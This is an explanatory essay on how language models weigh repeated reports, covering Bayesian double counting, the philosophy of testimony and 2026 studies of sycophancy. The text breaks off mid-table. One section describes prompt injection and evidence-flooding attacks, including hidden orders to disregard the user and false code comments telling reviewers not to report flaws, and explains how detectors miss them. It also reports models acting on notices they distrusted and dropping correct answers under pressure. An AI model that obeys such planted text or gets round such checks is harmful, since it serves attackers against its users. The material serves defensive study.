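# How language models weigh repeated testimony and whether they track source independence

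## Why ten reports can be worth no more than one

People learn much of what they know from other people's reports, and a claim that many people report usually deserves more belief than a claim one person makes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on reports even more, because nearly everything they work from is text somebody else wrote. How much an additional report should count depends on where it came from. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers have worked on that problem for decades, and in 2026 a series of experiments tested how language models handle it.

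Suppose ten people each state that a ferry left harbour before noon. All ten may have stood on the quay and looked, or one may have looked while the other nine read her message and passed it on as their own. A reader who has only the ten statements cannot tell which happened. The statements are much stronger evidence in the first case, because all ten people would have to be mistaken for the claim to be false, rather than just the one whose message was copied.

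### Reports, copies and roots

Philosophers disagree over what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists several definitions. C. A. J. Coady's requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly, while Elizabeth Fricker's places no limit on the subject or on the speaker's relation to the facts. The wider definition is more useful for the text a language model reads, because it is often unclear whether the writer was in a position to know. It counts any statement that something is so as testimony. A report is one such statement of a claim, whether in an article, a post, a witness's statement or a message from another program.

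A copy is a report that repeats an earlier one and adds no observation. Wording is a poor guide to whether a report is a copy. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a paper on systems built from many AI programs, Bara (2026) points out that independent evidence can produce nearly identical reports, while summary and translation can make reports from a single source look unrelated.

The value of repeated reports depends on their evidence roots, which are the original observations, documents or studies from which the reports derive. The ferry story has ten roots if all ten people looked for themselves, but only one if nine of them copied. Each claim in a document has its own root or roots, so two articles can share a measurement for one claim and carry separate evidence for another (*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, 2026). For instance, two newspapers might both take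 the ferry's departure time from the harbour log but interview different passengers about the crowding on board.

Provenance is the record of where a report came from and what it was derived from. Bara treats it as a graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the person or program that made the second had access to information from the first. Following the arrows back from nine copied reports leads to the one person on the quay. A reader who treats each report as a separate observation is double counting. Journalists guard against this with the two-source rule, which Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) observe in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* requires independent sources, not just separate publications.

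### Independent, given the truth

Two reports are independent, in the sense that matters here, if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely once the truth of the claim is fixed. Good witnesses tend to agree because the claim is true, and fixing its truth keeps that agreement from counting as dependence.

Suppose each witness is right 70% of the time, whether or not the ferry left before noon, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second witness will say "before noon" is 0.5. Once the first witness has said it, that chance rises to 0.58. The first statement is evidence that the ferry left before noon, which makes the second statement more likely even though the witnesses have not influenced each other. If the reader already knows that the ferry left before noon, the second witness says so with probability 0.7, whatever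 the first one said.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* puts this in symbols. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second witness report it. The reports are conditionally independent when

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

The fact "screens off" one report from the other. Neither equation holds if the second witness copies the first. If the ferry left late, an honest second observer would wrongly say "before noon" with probability 0.3, but a copyist would say it with probability 1 whenever the first witness did.

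*Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), gives an example that uses dice instead of witnesses. A drawer holds dice with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks one at random and rolls it twice, getting a 7 and then an 11. For any given die, the two rolls are independent. But for someone who doesn't know which die was picked, the 7 makes the 11 more likely, because it rules out the dice with four and six sides.

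Keeping witnesses apart does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer that people are independent because they did not affect one another, since shared evidence and shared circumstances also make their errors correlated. For example, two strangers who read the time off the same slow clock will both be wrong.

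### What the arithmetic gives

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and odds of q convert back to a probability of q/(1 + q). The rule is then

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds of a claim before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Orloff and Bloom show that when several pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, their Bayes factors multiply.

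A report from a witness who is right 70% of the time has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. With even prior odds, one report gives posterior odds of 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 0.70. A second independent report multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, to 5.44 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.845. After ten independent reports, the odds are about 4,784 to 1.

| Reports of the claim | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all but the first are copies |
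|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.70 |

The values in the column for copies stay the same because the nine copyists would have repeated the observer's report whether it was right or wrong. All ten reports assert the claim whenever the observer does, which has probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The ratio is 2.33, the same as for a single report. If the claim were false, ten separate observers would all mistakenly assert it only about six times in a million.

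Double counting is therefore a large error. A reader who treats the nine copies as independent observations puts the risk of being wrong at about 1 in 4,800 when it is really 3 in 10. The problem remains if the reader starts out more sceptical. If the claim initially had only a 1% chance of being true, ten independent reports would raise that chance to about 98%, while one report and nine copies would raise it to 2.3%.

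Real collections of reports mostly fall between these extremes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which has to combine many overlapping indicators into one probability, uses Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire-service report would give him slightly more evidence, because an editor may have checked the story before printing it, but less than two papers that had each done their own reporting. The effective number of such partly dependent reports is the number of independent reports that would provide the same evidence, and it is smaller than the actual count.

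### Where a language model meets the same claim many times

Language models encounter repeated claims most directly in conversation. A user may state a claim, return to it several messages later and paste in a dozen posts that agree with it. The model works from all of this text when it writes its next reply, and the text may contain no sign that the posts share a source unless somebody has said where they came from.

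Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program looks through a collection of documents, or the web, for the passages that best match the user's question. It adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model receives as input, so the model can answer using facts that were not in its training data. But a search that ranks passages by how well they match the question tends to rank copies of a good match highly too, so a story that ten websites reprinted can fill most of the list. Someone can publish copies on purpose to get this result, without resorting to prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model in the text.

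Reports can also come from other AI programs. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, often with tools, and developers now combine many agents in one system. Bara describes how a coordinating program may multiply reports by sending one document to several agents, feeding one agent's output to another, or pooling the answers of several instances of the same model. The system itself then makes the reports dependent, and it can mistake their agreement for corroboration. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, add that this can also happen through agent memory. An agent that saves a conclusion and reads it back later may treat its own earlier report as new.

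Finally, repetition in training text affects a language model before anyone asks it a question. The model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing, and training adjusts its parameters to make the text that actually came next more probable. If nine passages in ten say that the ferry left at eleven, a model with no other information scores best by giving "eleven" a probability of about 90%. This is true whether nine people looked at the clock or eight of them copied the ninth. Developers remove near-identical text from training data, mainly to reduce memorisation, but reworded copies can remain.

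Experiments support the claim that models are sensitive to frequency. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that models recall a fact better the more often it appears in training text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied how much exposure models had to an association during further training. The effect grew with exposure in all nine runs, though on average about ten times as steeply for a Ministral model as for a Llama model. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models on text that mixed well-known facts with false versions of them. The models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases when false versions made up a tenth of the text, 27–33% when they made up half, and more than 55% when they made up nine tenths or more. The study did not compare copied falsehoods with independently sourced ones, so its results are evidence that frequency matters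 but do not directly test double counting.

Training can also do more than reproduce how often each claim appears. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the four model sizes in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, while the smaller sizes did not favor it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the largest model gave the correct solution only 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers.

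### Three questions to keep apart

Independent reports of a claim should influence any reader, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer when a claim is repeated. A fair test of whether repetition alone changes a model's answers has to repeat a claim without adding new information.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, built such a test for 13 models whose parameters are public. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, one from a government agency and one from a social media account. The models tended to side with the government. When they printed the social media table twice under the same account name, all 13 models switched to the repeated version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, compared with 34 when the two copies carried different account names. When a single table carried both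 account names, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept to the government's version. Repeating the table therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second source. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to pick an answer without step-by-step reasoning, so newer ones may well do better.

Whether a model can recognise dependence is a separate question. Signs of dependence might include a shared wire-service credit, the registration number of a clinical trial or a plain note that all the reports are reprints. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found indications that most of the models it tested were sensitive to at least some forms of source dependence. It also found that claims about where evidence came from change how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing authenticates those claims. False claims about provenance could therefore mislead a model.

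A model can recognise that two reports come from the same study and still count them as independent evidence, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) shows. The paper tested GPT-5.5 with the main report of a clinical trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report of a different trial called ARISE. When asked which of the two later papers was independent, the model chose ARISE in all ten calls. In five separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration every time.

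## Manipulation by command and manipulation by false evidence

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest ferry crossing on Saturday, and the assistant searches the web for timetables and prices. A dishonest ferry company could hide instructions on its page for the assistant to disregard the user and buy a ticket there at any price. It could also give no instructions and publish pages falsely reporting that its rival has cancelled Saturday's sailings. The user may end up with the same overpriced ticket either way.

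The hidden order is a prompt injection, and it succeeds only if the assistant obeys someone with no right to direct it. The false cancellation notices can mislead even an assistant that follows its user's wishes exactly. The assistant still looks for the cheapest available crossing, but picks the wrong one because it believes the notices. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) calls this an attack by content. The attack is evidence flooding when the attacker places many false, redundant or coordinated claims where a model will read them as evidence.

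### Defences that look for an order

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stretch of text. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this uniformity makes prompt injection possible. The usual explanation is that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data, or for deciding which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

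One response is to rank instructions by who issued them. The developer's instructions typically rank above the user's, which rank above anything in a web page. Wallace and colleagues introduced this idea as the instruction hierarchy. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on examples of the hierarchy makes them better at resisting conflicting orders from less trusted sources. But a false cancellation notice doesn't conflict with any instruction. The user asked for the cheapest available crossing, and the notice is a claim about which crossings are available, so the ranking gives the model no reason to reject it.

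Developers can also mark untrusted text so that the model can tell where it begins and ends. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), which studies how suspects might mislead a model that examines their seized devices, discusses a version called spotlighting. Spotlighting cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%, although an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. The model still has to take facts from the marked text, and the marks don't show which of those facts are false.

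Other defences run a separate detector over the text. DataSentinel, which Breitinger and colleagues also describe, adds an instruction and raises an alarm if the untrusted text diverts the model from following it. A passage that only makes a false claim doesn't divert the model, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) measured this weakness in a small model, using passages that fluently state false facts, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season. The model flagged 14.3% of them before its developers tuned it to catch injected instructions, and 0.7% afterwards. The tuning probably made the model better at spotting instructions but less likely to flag text that is odd in other ways.

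Detectors have trouble even with the commands they are built to find. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several on the outputs of an agent's tools and found that some raised false alarms on a fifth of the harmless outputs. When the threshold was set to keep false alarms at 1%, almost every injected output went undetected.

### How often false statements succeed

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document about a subject such as health, finance or charity. The model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user. Claude Sonnet 4 did best but still included 61.7% of the documents, while three models included 98.3%. The models included documents about fake charities almost every time.

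The rates fell sharply when Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document and a critical note about its source. With both in the prompt, 18 of the 19 models passed on 10% or less. But these corrections were always right, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims. All 60 documents were misleading, so the test could not show whether the same warnings would make models discard sound documents.

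In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards compared false information with other kinds of planted text. They tampered with source material and had five models use it to write compliance documents, such as hazard summaries and quality reports. Attempts to falsify a fact succeeded every time with GPT-4o, nearly always with three small open models, and in 45% of trials with the most robust model, a version of Claude Sonnet. Attempts to override the original instructions worked on GPT-4o 30% of the time and never worked on Claude.

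The experiment doesn't separate commands from assertions cleanly enough to show that models resist the former and believe the latter. The falsifying text generally told the model that a value was wrong and needed changing, which is itself an instruction. Watson and colleagues suggest that this text succeeded because it looked like an ordinary correction, which models handle every day. They also scored attacks by searching the output for planted text, which may count a warning that quotes the false value as a success. The result is good evidence that an order to change a fact is harder to resist than an open challenge to the developer's instructions, but weaker evidence about bare assertions.

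Models did much better in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find the flaws. The programs had either no comments or false ones, such as a claim that a security team had already audited and approved the code. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what a program does.

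The false comments made no statistically significant difference to how many flaws any of the eight models found. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to about 92%. The weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, went from 53% to 58%. At least some of the comments also told the reviewer not to report the flaw, so the test mixed false assertions with commands.

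Thornton offers several explanations, the most relevant being that a model can check a claim about code against the code itself. If a comment says that a program cleans its input and the next line shows that it does not, the model has better evidence than the comment. A model that reads a false price in a supplier's document usually has nothing to check it against. This difference would account for much of the gap between Thornton's results and Schlichtkrull's, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

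Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to the models' responses. *ALIBI* (2026) tested adaptive attacks and found that comments tailored to the code consistently led several types of detector to drop correct reports of flaws. Being able to check a claim helps a model, but may not be enough against an attacker who can give a plausible reason why the apparent flaw is harmless.

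### A speaker who presses a claim

A user who insists on a false claim doesn't clearly fit either category. Users are entitled to instruct a model, but that gives them no special authority over facts. Researchers use the term factual sycophancy for a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user favours a wrong one. They often explain it as a side effect of training models to please people.

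Shapira, Cheng and Orgad think this puts too much emphasis on pleasing the user (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, October 2026). They gave multiple-choice questions to two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, and to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a sentence that endorsed a plausible wrong option. Different versions of the sentence attributed that option to, for example, the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, a lookup tool or several independent sources.

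The models followed false claims from every type of source, but they followed apparently credible outside sources far more often than the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer. They behaved much the same whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the reply, so approval-seeking can't explain most of the effect.

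Shapira and colleagues also varied the source's stated reliability, telling models that it was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models adopted its wrong answer more often as the stated figure rose.

The change is in the right direction, but whether its size is right depends on the model's initial confidence. Suppose a reader facing a question with ten options gives one answer a 90% chance and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the other nine. A source then names one of those nine. If the source's errors also fall evenly across the wrong options, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

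| Stated accuracy of the source | Probability of the answer it names | Probability of the reader's original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 89% |
| 50% | 9% | 83% |
| 90% | 48% | 48% |

This reader should keep the original answer when contradicted by a source that is right half the time, and should be undecided when the source is as reliable as the reader. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that models follow this calculation, and they point out that the quantities it needs are usually unknown in ordinary conversation.

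De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) made a larger comparison of social pressures in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models whose parameters are public), ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a true and a false answer. They kept only the questions on which a model favoured the true answer without pressure, then measured how often each kind of pressure flipped its preference.

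| What the prompt added | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 0.55 |
| The user is very sure of it | 0.47 |
| A random person endorses it | 0.46 |
| The user believes it, at the three lower levels of certainty | 0.34, 0.24, 0.17 |
| A reward for giving it | 0.33 |
| Majority opinion favours it | 0.21 |
| Social details, with no answer endorsed | below 0.01 |

Majority opinion had less than half the effect of one random person's testimonial, which is surprising if models give a claim more weight when more people hold it. But the result is a poor test of whether they do, because the prompts also differed in wording, and a bare reference to a majority doesn't establish whether its members reached their views separately.

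Flip rates also combine two things that De Marez and colleagues separate. They define a model's truth margin as

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer),

measured before any pressure. Pressure changes the margin to Sₜ, and the answer flips when Sₜ falls below zero, so the push toward the false answer has to be larger than S₀. A model that gives the truth a probability of 80% has a margin of about 1.4, and one that gives it 95% has a margin of about 2.9. A push of 2 flips the less certain model, leaving it with a 35% probability for the truth, while the more certain one still gives the truth 72%. Both were equally sensitive to the pressure.

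A model's worst-case vulnerability depended mainly on its size. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually made large models more robust but could make small ones less so. The gains in robustness came mainly from a wider truth margin. The flip rates in the table are averages over many small models, and larger current models may well have lower rates.

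Where a single false claim appears can also affect whether models accept it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 20 models accepted medical errors more often when they appeared in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. The study used 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

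A speaker can also press a claim by repeating it. University of Arizona researchers tested this with false statements in long conversations. According to Kelley's *Study*, a news article from the university, they tested seven models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another.

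These models date from 2022 (GPT-3.5) to January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), so the results are little evidence of how current systems behave. Some of the measurements are also unreliable. Kelley reports that DeepSeek ranked as the most persuadable mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers. In Stuff (2026), a researcher describes a newer test that pressured five chatbots in conversations about films and novels. Claude resisted falsehoods best, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

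### False claims that lead to actions

Commands and false evidence are harder to tell apart when a false claim is meant to make an agent act. A fake payment notice, for example, is both a claim that a debt exists and a request for money. If the user then tells the agent to pay, the user is entitled to give that order, and only the reason for it is false.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested five models on 196 false notices about matters such as payments, login details and schedule changes. Each model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for doing so. Models often acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy (3 or below). Gemini-3.6-Flash did so 27% of the time, and the four open models, which were smaller and mostly older, did so 63–99% of the time.

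The user's request accounted for much of this. When users forwarded a notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, without requesting the action, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among notices that models distrusted, the rate of harmful actions dropped from 67% to 27%. Making notices look more like scams had much less effect, reducing harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points even though it lowered the average credibility rating by almost a full point.

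The distinction explains what went wrong, but it doesn't divide real attacks into two separate groups. A notice can contain both a false claim and a request, and a user can turn the claim into a legitimate order. The type of action also matters. Gemini refused every false notice that asked for payment or login details, but it carried out 48% of those about schedules and other practical arrangements, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. Kanaan and colleagues point out that models often had no way to check these practical claims. An assistant that moves a meeting at its user's request, after a notice about a room change, may be doing what the user wants.

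### Why a model cannot ignore untrusted text

An assistant that refused to believe anything from an untrusted source would be safe from false evidence but nearly useless for research. It would give every retrieved report a Bayes factor of 1, leaving its beliefs unchanged, so it could not learn that a ferry had been cancelled. Schlichtkrull argues that gathering information requires being open to persuasion, and that the difficulty is identifying what should not persuade.

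The instruction hierarchy ranks sources by their right to give orders, so it is a bad guide to how reliable they are about facts. Search results and tool outputs rank at the bottom, but *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) notes that the top few search results, or the output of a short program, are usually more reliable about facts than the user or the model's own memory. The paper found that some models gave text from tools more influence than the hierarchy allows, and suggests that they may have learned this from training examples in which tools were usually right.

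Attempts to make models more resistant to false claims often make them less responsive to true ones. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half of the user's suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, but the lower rate does not necessarily make Opus the better model. When a credible source made the suggestions, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also reduced how often they followed reliable sources.

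The researchers found a likely reason in two smaller open models. They set 1,000 parameters, out of billions, to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to the user. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but also became less likely to accept a correction from a reliable source. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same.

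Warnings can have a similar drawback. In experiments by Kanaan and colleagues, a simple warning about misinformation cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests that Gemini carried out from 89% to 48%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on false notices paired with genuine ones, and having it rate credibility first, gave a better balance. Harmful actions on real attacks fell from 78% to 27%, and the model still completed 97% of genuine requests. Without the credibility rating, harmful actions fell only from 92% to 71%, and the result varied between training runs. Deleting the untrusted text can also make a model less accurate. When Thornton removed all comments from the code, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, probably because some comments had been helping it understand the programs.

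Schlichtkrull recommends that agents, like careful human readers, look for other documents that support or refute a claim and find out who is behind it. This approach depends heavily on source independence. Misleading documents on different sites often cluster, so an agent that tries to confirm a false cancellation notice may find several more copies of it.

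## When agreement among witnesses is evidence

The writer of a second notice about a cancelled sailing may have just copied the first, or may have phoned the harbour to check before repeating it. A reader can't tell which from the notice alone. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a report whose author got the claim from someone else, and much of the debate starts from the example of a guru.

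### The guru and the followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice could count how many other experts take each side, but Goldman objects that one side may consist of a guru and followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions. So if the guru does better than chance, a rule that gives some weight to anyone who does better than chance would count every follower as well.

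Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why this is a mistake. Let A be the claim, E₁ the event that the guru asserts it, and E₂ the event that a follower does. (Goldman writes about what experts believe, but the argument is the same for what they report.) The Bayes factor of the two reports together is

[P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not-A)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)].

The left-hand ratio is the Bayes factor of the guru's report alone, and the right-hand ratio is the further factor from the follower's report. For an obedient follower, the right-hand ratio is 1/1, as it was for the copyists on the quay, so the follower's report doesn't change the odds.

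The follower doesn't have to be perfectly obedient for this to hold. Someone who goes along with the guru 80% of the time, and is no more likely to do so when the guru is right, contributes a ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement is additional evidence only if

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A).

The follower must be more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. This requirement is weaker than full independence, and Goldman describes two ways to meet it. The follower might make a separate observation or run a separate experiment. Or the follower might listen to the guru's reasons, look for objections the guru missed, and agree only after answering them.

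Goldman accepts that a novice may reasonably presume scientists are partly independent, because they often criticise one another's work. But when experts are divided, the larger side doesn't automatically have the better evidence. Suppose ten people who all rely on one source assert a claim, two independent witnesses deny it, and the shared source and each witness are right 70% of the time. With even prior odds, the claim has only a 30% chance of being true. Goldman gives the example of creationism, which would not become more credible than evolutionary biology if creationists outnumbered biologists.

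A novice usually doesn't know how experts reached their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence about whether the experts' opinions are independent should assume they are, and so go by how many experts hold each view. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

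David Coady (2007), not the C. A. J. Coady who proposed a definition of testimony, agrees in *When experts disagree* that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that a wholly dependent opinion can still add evidence. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman's calculation treats the probabilities as fixed, but they measure what it is rational for the novice to believe, and that can change when the novice learns who agrees with whom. People who repeat everything a forecaster says may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. Their agreement is then evidence that this forecaster is worth hearing.

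Suppose a listener thinks a guru is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a fraud, who is right 50% of the time. If a claim was as likely to be true as false before the guru made it, it now has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose also that a typical follower would adopt 90% of experts but only 30% of frauds as gurus, and repeats everything their guru says. When the listener hears one follower repeat the claim, the chance that the guru is an expert rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the claim is true rises from 70% to 80%.

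This follower never examines the claim, yet satisfies Goldman's inequality. For the listener, the probability that the follower repeats the guru is 0.69 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, because a guru who has just said something true is more likely to be an expert. The example therefore refutes the idea that dependent opinions add nothing, but it doesn't contradict the inequality as long as the inequality uses the listener's probabilities.

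The followers' endorsements also can't make the guru's claim more than 90% likely, however many there are, because an expert is right only 90% of the time. If the followers all chose the guru after reading the same flattering profile, their choices aren't independent, and the listener should count them as one endorsement.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett distinguishes a follower's good opinion of a source from the agreement that results. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after concluding that she is good at logic. An onlooker learns something from the copied answer only if they don't already know that Chad thought well of her. His opinion would have been just as good a reason to trust Beth if he had missed the exam.

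Coady makes a similar case for rumours. People tend not to pass on stories they find implausible, so if a rumour has spread widely, many people have found it plausible. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate scientists, who can recognise good work in their field without repeating it, but not for rumours in general. People judge plausibility partly by what they already believe. The medieval story that Jews murdered Christian children spread among people whose prejudices it suited, so its spread was no evidence that it was true.

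Alexandra cites research on workplace rumours that found they were mostly accurate and became more accurate as they circulated. Employees have a stake in whether such a rumour is true, several of them are likely to have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. Where these conditions are missing, the number of people repeating a story is a much poorer guide to whether it is true.

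### Followers who check

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that an opinion can rest completely on someone else's and still add weight as evidence. As Barnett describes her argument, this depends on whether the follower relies on the source autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what the follower already knows. A follower who uncritically repeats the source adds nothing, but Lackey thinks this is because such a follower is irrational, so no principle about dependence is needed to explain it.

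Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. They all say the chicken is male. Dawn uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and says it is female. An onlooker should be undecided, despite the millions on one side. If Dawn had said nothing, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, the same as if only one person had judged its strut.

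Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another when somebody who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This condition covers both the copied exam answer and the chickens, but Barnett acknowledges that it doesn't cover every worthless opinion. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it shows a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Nobody who knows her answer can predict his with certainty, yet his adds nothing to hers. This follows from Goldman's inequality, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

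Lackey is right that checking can make a dependent report valuable. In one version of the exam, Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1, or 83%. Chad always agrees when she is right and has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, so his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would have raised the probability to 96%. If Chad looks over her work but never changes an answer, the probability stays at 83%.

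The same calculation applies to a follower who checks some of the guru's claims and repeats only those that pass. Suppose the guru is right 70% of the time and the follower's check passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

| What the follower does | Chance of repeating a true claim | Chance of repeating a false claim | Probability of a repeated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats everything | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
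| Repeats four claims in five, at random | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Checks every claim, repeats those that pass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.875 |
| Checks half, repeats only those that pass | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| Checks half, repeats those that pass and all unchecked ones | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Prefers a good story, which is more often false | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

When a follower who checks only half the claims and stays silent about the rest repeats a claim, this supports it as much as repetition by a follower who checks them all. A follower who also repeats unchecked claims adds less than half as much support. Silence also matters. If a follower checks half the claims and repeats only those that pass, their silence about a claim lowers its probability from 70% to 60%. A listener who hears only from the followers who spoke up, and doesn't know how many stayed silent, will therefore be too confident.

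The 30% figure applies to false claims that the guru has already accepted, which may be harder to catch than false claims in general. If the guru relied on a forged letter and the follower checks the claim against the same letter, the claim will pass every time. If two followers consult the same harbour log, the second check adds little unless the first follower might have misread the log.

Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who are each right five times in six but never get the same question wrong. When they agree, they are certain to be right, whereas two independent students of the same ability who agree still have a 4% chance of being wrong. Few real pairs complement each other so perfectly, but even a partial difference in weaknesses is a good reason to consult people with different training.

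### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Two witnesses could easily agree by chance that a ferry left "in the morning", but it would be much more surprising if both named the same lorry, out of a hundred numbered ones, as the one leaking fuel. That kind of agreement can be strong evidence even if neither witness is very reliable.

Suppose each witness has only a 20% chance of having seen the lorry's number, and otherwise picks a number at random. If one witness names lorry 62, there is a 21% chance that it is the right one. If a second, independent witness also names lorry 62, the chance rises to 87%, because two people who were guessing would rarely pick the same number. The agreement also makes each witness more credible, raising their individual chance of having seen the number from 20% to 84%.

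The effect depends on how many answers were possible. The right-hand column below adds a 10% chance that the second witness copied the first.

| Equally likely answers | One witness | Two independent witnesses | Two witnesses, 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
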